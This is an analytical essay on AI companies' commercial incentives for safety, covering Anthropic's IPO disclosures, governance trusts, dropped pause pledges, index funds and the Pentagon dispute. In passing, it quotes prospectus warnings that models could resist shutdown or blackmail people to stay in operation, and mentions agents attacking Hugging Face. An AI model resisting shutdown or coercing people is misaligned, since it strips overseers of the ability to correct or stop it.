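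Customers may still pay for some protection against catastrophe without meaning to. A bank that does not want an AI agent to break into other companies' computers, or its own, is asking for better control of the agent, which might also prevent a catastrophe. The strength of this demand depends on who the customers are. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that how AI companies choose to make money may lead users to demand more safety or less. A developer that sells to hospitals will hear about safety more often than one that sells advertising.

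More reliable AI agents can also increase catastrophic risk. A business customer that sees an agent make fewer mistakes may give it more authority and stop checking its work. This risk compensation could make the remaining failures more damaging.

### The argument for building anyway

Someone worried about AI might stay out of the industry if customers will not pay for lower catastrophic risk and a company that slows down alone achieves little. The usual argument for joining is that others will build the technology anyway, so a careful developer should take part if its presence lowers the total risk.

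Let r be the risk from the careful developer's own models, a the risk it adds by speeding up everyone else, and b the amount by which it reduces the risk from its rivals, for example by taking their customers or giving them better safety methods. If the probabilities are small enough to add together, it should build when

r + a < b.

Suppose three companies each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 12%. A careful fourth company would add 1%, but its example would lead each of the others to cut its risk to 3%. If the fourth company's entry did not speed up the race, the total would fall to 10%. If its entry made the others hurry, and this added 1% back to each one's risk, the total would be 13%, so the careful company should have stayed out.

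A careful company can reduce total risk by building AI, even if its own AI is not safe, as long as it lowers the risk from its rivals by more than the risk it adds. This comparison leaves out the benefits of AI, which might justify building it even if total risk rose a little.

Amodei calls Anthropic's way of competing on safety a "race to the top". As he explains it, the company publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, its responsible practices attract the best staff and put pressure on competitors to match them, and its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic could in this way make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist. He denies that the phrase means building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

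Recruitment is his main example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to be careful even if no customer will pay for it, because researchers are scarce and many worry about catastrophe.

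Recruits are an imperfect signal, though. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but worries that people who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety work to fit in, which would mislead other companies about what candidates want.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that by trying to lead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. Amodei accepts part of this objection, writing that the race to the top on safety works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that it still works to some extent from behind, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to try to be first.

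The models mostly support the objection. Adding a competitor usually raises the danger in *Racing to the Precipice* and makes every company race harder in Gan's model. But the competitors in each model are all alike, so the models leave out the main thing Anthropic hopes to do, which is to set a good example. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* comes closest to including a careful entrant. In its model, cautious entry by a public body can help in some circumstances, but a public body, unlike a company, might not need to win customers or repay investors.

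Every developer can also believe the argument about itself. If four companies were each convinced that their own models carried a 1% risk and everyone else's 4%, at most one could be right on both counts, yet all four could conclude that they should build. The people who start AI companies are also likely to be those most confident in their own caution. Nobody can check the answer afterwards, because b depends on what rivals would have done if the company did not exist. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and he says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence of its sincerity, but they do not show that the total risk is lower.

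The company also has a strong financial interest in the conclusion. In the worked example, shareholders stood to gain from a project that made the world worse off. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, when the companies manage to slow down, the leader waits while its rival catches up.

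## What companies disclose and promise

In the prospectus for its listing, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law requires a company to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and buyers can sue if the prospectus misleads them. Companies also make promises in their charters, which bind their directors, and in their safety policies, which they can usually rewrite at will.

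### The warning and the sale

CBS News counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing that Anthropic made in October 2026 (28%). Much of that covers dangers that any software company faces, such as lawsuits and stolen data, but Anthropic also warned that its models could "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to stay in operation. It said that criminals could use the models to develop weapons, and that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

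In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. He also points out that its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The filing lists this process as a danger, but Anthropic also told investors that without recursive self-improvement it would lose to its rivals.

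The financial figures also need careful reading. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 but an operating loss of only $693 million. Most of the difference comes from notes that Anthropic had issued to raise money and that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

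Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The investment firm Altimeter asked for $5 billion worth, its largest request in 20 years. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, still above the offer price, even though the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 11% since early October.

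### Why lawyers list remote risks

Jay Ritter, who studies stock listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The Securities Act of 1933 gives them a strong reason to, because buyers can sue if a company left an important fact out of its registration documents, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. They can claim up to the difference between the offer price and what the shares are worth afterwards.

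If an accident cut Anthropic's shares from $83 to $42 and a court decided that the company should have warned of it, buyers could claim about $40 billion, because Anthropic and its founders sold about 979 million shares in the offering. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that lawsuit would cost the company $40,000 on average, enough to pay a lawyer to write a warning. The company would therefore include the same warning whether the chance of the accident was one in a million or one in ten.

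This reasoning applies less directly to the most extreme warning, about human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. But Anthropic's executives had spoken publicly about extinction for years. If they had omitted this warning, a buyer who lost money in a smaller accident could have quoted those speeches against them.

The State of AI argues that the warning deserves more weight because it appears in a prospectus, a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy. Talking about existential risk had previously been easy for Anthropic and had helped it stand out as the responsible developer. This is a fair point about sincerity, since the company's lawyers are unlikely to have approved the phrase if management thought the idea absurd. But companies face much harsher legal penalties for omitting risks than for exaggerating them, and the warning gives no probability.

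High demand after the warning doesn't show that investors weighed it, since some probably never read it. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen found that changes in the wording of companies' annual and quarterly reports predicted lower returns for months afterwards, so investors were slow to notice even information that affected their profits. The warning was also no longer new by October, a month after Hubinger's post.

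An investor who had read all of the company's disclosures could still have bought the shares. If Anthropic would be worth $1.67 trillion without any risk of disaster, a 10% chance of losing everything reduces its value to about $1.5 trillion. Outsiders see only the $1.5 trillion, so they cannot tell whether buyers discounted a higher value for the risk or made no discount at all.

The risk of extinction gives a buyer even less reason to hesitate. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, Mowshowitz writes that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". His argument is a moral one, and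 one investor who stays away barely changes the danger because someone else buys the shares.

### Who could slow Anthropic down

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

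This duty protects directors who give up profit for safety but doesn't require them to do so. Delaware courts will accept almost any balance that informed directors strike, provided they have no personal interest in the decision. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Going public therefore reduced the stake needed to sue from about $30 billion to $2 million. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly.

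Anthropic added a second safeguard in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which earns no profits but lets the Trust elect and remove directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow in stages, from one of five to two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

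The prospectus describes a board with seven seats. The Trust elects three directors. Other shareholders elect three more, but the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes, so they decide the result. The Trust nominates the seventh director, who can break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must agree to the choice.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The Trust's majority depends on one director, and the exemption which that majority makes possible helps a founder gain a say over that director.

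The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

Shareholders can also change the Trust. According to company documents and lawyers' accounts from before the listing, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe against the trustees' actions. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists two routes to such an amendment until November 2025, one of which required 75% of the voting power, excluding some classes of shares. Mowshowitz writes that under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote on such matters with shares they receive mostly in proportion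 to their charitable pledges.

These rules protect a cautious approach from investors much better than from the founders. If investors want Anthropic to go faster and the founders refuse, the investors lose, because all the ordinary shares have only 49.9% of the votes. If the founders want to go faster and the trustees object, the trustees can count on three of the seven directors, and the founders may be able to rewrite the Trust with employees' help. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

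The founders have some personal reason to be careful. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings that total about 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the offer price, and the founders have promised to give away 80%. A founder who keeps $4 billion out of $20 billion gains less personally from taking risks, though the causes that receive the other $16 billion still benefit from a higher share price.

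### OpenAI's board and its restructuring

The best evidence on whether such powers hold under pressure comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had clear legal authority and no duty to investors. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

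OpenAI's board did not give safety as its reason for firing Sam Altman in 2023, so the dispute was not purely a conflict between safety and profit. Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem. They can choose directors, but the company is worth little without its researchers, many of whom own shares.

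OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the corporation, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The restructuring also removed the limits on how much investors could earn.

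The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, did not block the change, but they obtained conditions. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. That duty is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests, and public officials can enforce it. But the boards of the Foundation and the company began with nearly the same members, so the Foundation would mostly be supervising itself.

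The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so there was no release for the committee to stop. That month, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before doing so widely. It also advised the company to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal team that reviews dangerous capabilities. California's attorney general, one of the two officials who had negotiated the conditions, sued OpenAI four months later.

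### Whether investors discount such structures

Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests and reduce the value of its ordinary shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This is another risk that a lawyer would list in any case. Before the filing, the data company PitchBook scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) and thought the details could move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5. PitchBook saw much more room for the score to fall than to rise, but the score doesn't measure how governance would affect the share price.

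OpenAI's old structure provides better evidence, because investors made some of their funding depend on changing it. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors clearly disliked the limits on their profits, but they then accepted a safety committee that could stop a release. They may have thought the committee would rarely use its power, or that an accident would cost them more than a delay.

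Research on founder control gives mixed results. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that American companies with two classes of shares were worth less when insiders had more of the votes and worth more when insiders had a larger share of the profits. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that such companies are valued more highly than others when they list, but the advantage fades over the next six to nine years. Anthropic's founders own roughly a tenth of the company but have just over half the votes, the kind of gap that *Extreme Governance* associates with a lower valuation.

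Neither study covers a company whose founders want control partly so they can turn down profits. Anthropic says its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Researchers therefore have nothing to compare it with and cannot observe what the shares would have sold for without the Trust. Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell above its price range, which puts a loose upper limit on any discount.

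### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea with the evaluator METR, explains the reasoning, which was that a company would work urgently to reduce a risk if it could not train its next model until it had done so. Other developers copied the approach, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies.

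OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, became more flexible in April 2025. The company stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that any such adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that OpenAI had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (versions with extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this off its list of changes.

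Anthropic narrowed its policy the next month so that its next security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. It released the first model under that standard about a week later.

Anthropic ended its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if competitors matched them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which would also be bad for safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

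The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It introduces a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was out by July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

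A promise to be careful regardless of what others do is hard to keep because, as in the previous section's two-company game, a careful company loses out to a reckless rival. A promise to be careful as long as the rival is careful is easier to keep and could leave both companies better off than if they raced. But each company has to be able to see what the other is doing, and one careless developer can release all the others from their promises.

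Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* accepts that Anthropic's reasoning makes sense on its own terms, but concludes that the principle behind the first policy is dead. Under that principle, a company should not build what it cannot confidently make safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy's history with the company's valuations. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it. Three months later, it raised money at a valuation of $965 billion.

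Tech Trenches does not claim that the money caused the change. The dates alone cannot show that it did, because Anthropic's and its competitors' models became more capable over the same years. But a pause becomes more expensive as a company's valuation grows. If a six-week delay costs about 1% of a company's value, as in the earlier estimate, the cost rises from $40 million at the first valuation to $3.8 billion at the second.

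Critics have also accused OpenAI of failing to follow its framework. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project says that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (unintended goals). OpenAI, which wrote, applied and interpreted the rule itself, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

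In its July index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It advised Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades may be harsher than a neutral judge's, but it did not single out one company.

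Laws can make such promises binding, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that Anthropic responded with a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

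The White House Accord that six companies signed in September is entirely voluntary, so it does not have this problem. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to oversee the monitoring, let outsiders assess it, and send both sets of reports to an independent board committee. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the developers were already doing most of this.

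The most useful part of the White House document may be an agreement to meet regularly about safety standards. Competitors who agree to slow down can break antitrust law, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to limit how fast their products improve. A White House document that encourages meetings might give them some protection against such claims. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called the approach "no substitute for hard law" in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

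### The dispute over Anthropic's record

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. It accused Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". About 80 people had signed when The National reported on it, and more than 1,000 later did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

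The signatories include Oliver Hart, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts that cannot specify everything in advance. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the group includes both people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up. The Center also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight.

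Calvin had made some of the same criticisms earlier in the autumn, and Amodei answered him at length. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz compares Calvin's list of criticisms with the list in Amodei's reply. Calvin's includes the end of the promise to pause, Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft federal law that would have overridden much state regulation. Amodei's includes delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biology questions very strictly, refusing the Pentagon's terms, declining to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

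At the offer price, that 5% was worth about $75 billion. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's choices were expensive. A real sacrifice is better evidence of concern than a promise, because an indifferent company would not make the sacrifice. But Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each choice.

The two lists can be reconciled. Anthropic gave up money, customers or time by making the choices on Amodei's list. Keeping the commitment it withdrew could have meant losing its place among the leading developers, which it regards as necessary for its mission. A company that thinks this way may give up profits and still refuse to stop development.

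The Center for AI Safety suggests another reason to discount friendly assessments. Anthropic's leaders fund much of the field of AI safety, so researchers may hesitate to criticise the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. The founders' charitable pledges will increase this influence now that they can sell their shares.

Companies have not always acted as their written commitments would suggest. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as saying that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only along with the rest of the industry. At the opening bell in November, however, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and eleven days later the company delayed its next training run. OpenAI had never made a promise to pause as strong as Anthropic's first one, but it told the Associated Press that it had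 recently paused training of its most advanced models (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). Altman also cited safety when he postponed OpenAI's listing to 2027, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

The executives who made these decisions could have decided otherwise. Experts told the Associated Press that the companies also stood to gain public favour and a chance to write their own rules. A voluntary delay shows that a company is willing to wait under present conditions, but investors and regulators cannot rely on the company to wait next time.

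### Why index funds might press for safety

Index funds own shares in nearly every listed company, so a catastrophe would hurt them much more than it would hurt someone who owned only Anthropic. Legal scholars such as Madison Condon and Jeffrey Gordon have argued that these funds should therefore press companies to reduce risks to the whole economy, even when this lowers a particular company's profits.

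In the worked example from the first section, a new model adds $100 billion to a company's value but carries a 0.1% chance of disaster. Suppose that a fund owns 5% of every listed company in the world, that these companies are together worth $100 trillion, and that the disaster would make all their shares worthless. The fund's share of the gain is $5 billion. Its expected loss is 0.1% of its $5 trillion portfolio, which is also $5 billion.

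The fund therefore breaks even at a risk of 0.1%, whereas an investor who owned only the AI company would accept a risk of up to 6.25%. The fund would also want the company to spend $5 billion to halve the risk, because the fund's share of the cost would be $250 million and its expected benefit $2.5 billion.

The case for stopping AI development is much weaker for the fund. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500. If a slowdown cut their value by 10%, a fund that tracked the index would lose 3.3%. The slowdown would benefit the fund only if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than 3.3 percentage points. An index fund manager with moderate views about the risk should therefore favour cheap precautions but oppose expensive delays.

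Index fund managers also get little of the benefit. If a fund charges 0.03% a year, the $2.5 billion gain brings its manager $750,000 in yearly fees. The manager has to pay for AI expertise and a dispute with the company out of those fees, while the portfolios of competing funds that did nothing rise just as much.

Investors who press companies for restraint also face legal risks. In November 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. A campaign to make several AI developers slow down together would resemble that alleged conduct. In February 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission warned that large shareholders who pressure management may lose the right to use simpler disclosure rules, and BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily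 stopped meeting with companies.

Shareholders have already voted on a number of AI proposals, including these:

| Company | Date | What the proposal asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Netflix | June 2024 | A similar report | 43% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | about 18% |
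| Microsoft | December 2024 | A report on the data it uses to train AI | 36% |

None of these proposals concerned catastrophe, and none passed, although they received more support than social proposals usually do. Even a majority vote would usually not have bound the board. The largest index funds rarely vote for proposals of this kind. In the 2024 season, Vanguard supported none of about 400 environmental and social proposals in the United States, and BlackRock supported about 4% of those it considered worldwide.

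Ignoring shareholders can be expensive. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. For years it had resisted activist shareholders' proposals on the subject at its annual meetings. Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times, presents the case as a warning to founders who keep control of their companies. A fund manager could have argued for the proposals on financial grounds alone.

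Even a determined fund could pressure few AI companies. The founders of Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic hold more than half the votes at their respective companies, and OpenAI has no public shareholders. Index funds also cannot sell Anthropic's shares while it remains in the indexes they copy, whatever they think of its governance.

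## Whether customers pay for safety and trust

Customers can put more pressure on an AI developer than index funds can, because they can switch to a rival. Whether this makes developers safer depends on how easily customers can switch and what they look for in a developer. By late 2026 business customers could switch easily, and most seemed to care mainly about coding ability and price.

### How alike the models have become

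In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks probably measure the gap more accurately.

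The price of a given level of ability has been falling for years. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Ramp, which handles corporate card payments for more than 70,000 American businesses, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports a drop of 21% in the month to early November in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. These averages also fall when customers move to weaker models, so they may overstate how fast the price of any one model is falling.

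Ramp records actual payments, which makes its data more useful than survey data. But the heaviest spenders in its data are mostly startups funded by venture capital, and Ramp shares several investors with Anthropic.

About 4% of business customers cancelled each month at both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). At that rate, a developer would lose 39% of its customers in a year. Many customers can switch without cancelling, because 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Metered use brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), so a customer can move its work to a rival and pay Anthropic less the same day. Long contracts give developers little protection. Kharazian, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account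 For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), found that they rarely commit a buyer to unusually high spending, and that the developers give discounts when they do.

Customers still pay more for the most capable models. In September these models processed about 45% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought but accounted for about 68% of the spending, so they cost roughly two and a half times as much per token as the rest. Only 6.4% of the businesses that spent money on AI used services offering open models, even though SemiAnalysis judged in August that the best Chinese open models could do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. The 6.4% figure would miss a company that ran an open model on its own servers. But rivals catch up within months, so a developer has good reason to look for something besides ability to sell.

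### What buyers say and what they pay for

In 2024 Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and large investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 people who make IT decisions at American companies. When they explained why their companies had changed models, 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. The differences are too small to rank the three reasons. Buyers who mentioned "security and safety" may have been thinking about protecting trade secrets from rivals rather than preventing pandemics.

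The general public says it wants safety too. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. But the question was about laws, and respondents didn't have to give up anything to agree. For a report published the same year, KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% said they were willing to trust it. So at least a fifth of respondents used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

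Experiments with real money test more directly whether customers will pay for safety, although the best ones concern privacy and the security of household devices. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) had 180 people make choices that could lead to an actual purchase. Participants were willing to pay significantly more for devices with better protection. They valued multi-factor authentication least among the improvements, mainly because it is a nuisance to use.

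In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker asked 3,108 MIT undergraduates for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza in return. Those offered pizza were much less likely to give false addresses, whatever they had said earlier about privacy. They gave up their friends' privacy for a pizza, whereas people in the other experiment paid to protect themselves. A buyer faces a similar choice between a model that is safe for its user and one that is safe for strangers.

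Customers don't all have equal influence on a developer. According to Kharazian, 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data, roughly 700 firms, provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies in that data. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Two customers, probably the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If these buyers don't ask for a precaution, the public's answers to Gallup's surveys make little commercial difference.

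### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic lost government business in 2026 because it would not give up two limits on how the military could use Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Both limits were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

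At a meeting on February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors. A Pentagon official had already claimed that one of three rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic still refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems (Kahn, 2026).

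Commoditisation made the refusal riskier, since a buyer with several good suppliers can choose the one with the fewest objections. But the Pentagon could not switch immediately. Its chief AI officer said in March that it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic tools used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

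Anthropic's direct losses were small. The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and several other agencies dropped Claude, and one business partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But the whole $200 million equals a little over two days of Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of 2026. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

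The bigger danger was that private companies would leave to protect their own government contracts. More than 100 enterprise customers raised concerns with Anthropic, which feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Hegseth had at first told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, but the formal designation was narrower. *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business* (Gold, 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers thought Microsoft could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon. Microsoft also asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting Anthropic.

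The California court blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that contractors may now have to report where they use Claude in government work, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

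The California judge attributed the government's action to Anthropic's speech, while the majority in Washington attributed it to the failure of the contract talks. If the Washington majority's view stands, a developer could face the same treatment merely for insisting on a safety limit in a negotiation.

Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Code Mastery Centre's blog post *Anthropic's Rise* (2026) reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in a single day and that Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store. This is the best evidence that some people will change products over a developer's principles. But switching from one free app to another costs nothing, and the percentage doesn't show how many people left. If one user in 1,000 uninstalls ChatGPT on an ordinary day, a 295% rise means about four in 1,000 did. OpenAI had also started showing advertisements in February, which gave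 people another reason to leave.

Businesses also went on buying. The table gives the share of Ramp's customers that paid each developer:

| Month | Anthropic | Anthropic's gain (points) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 2.8 | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | 4.9 | about 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 6.2 | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 3.8 | 32.3% |

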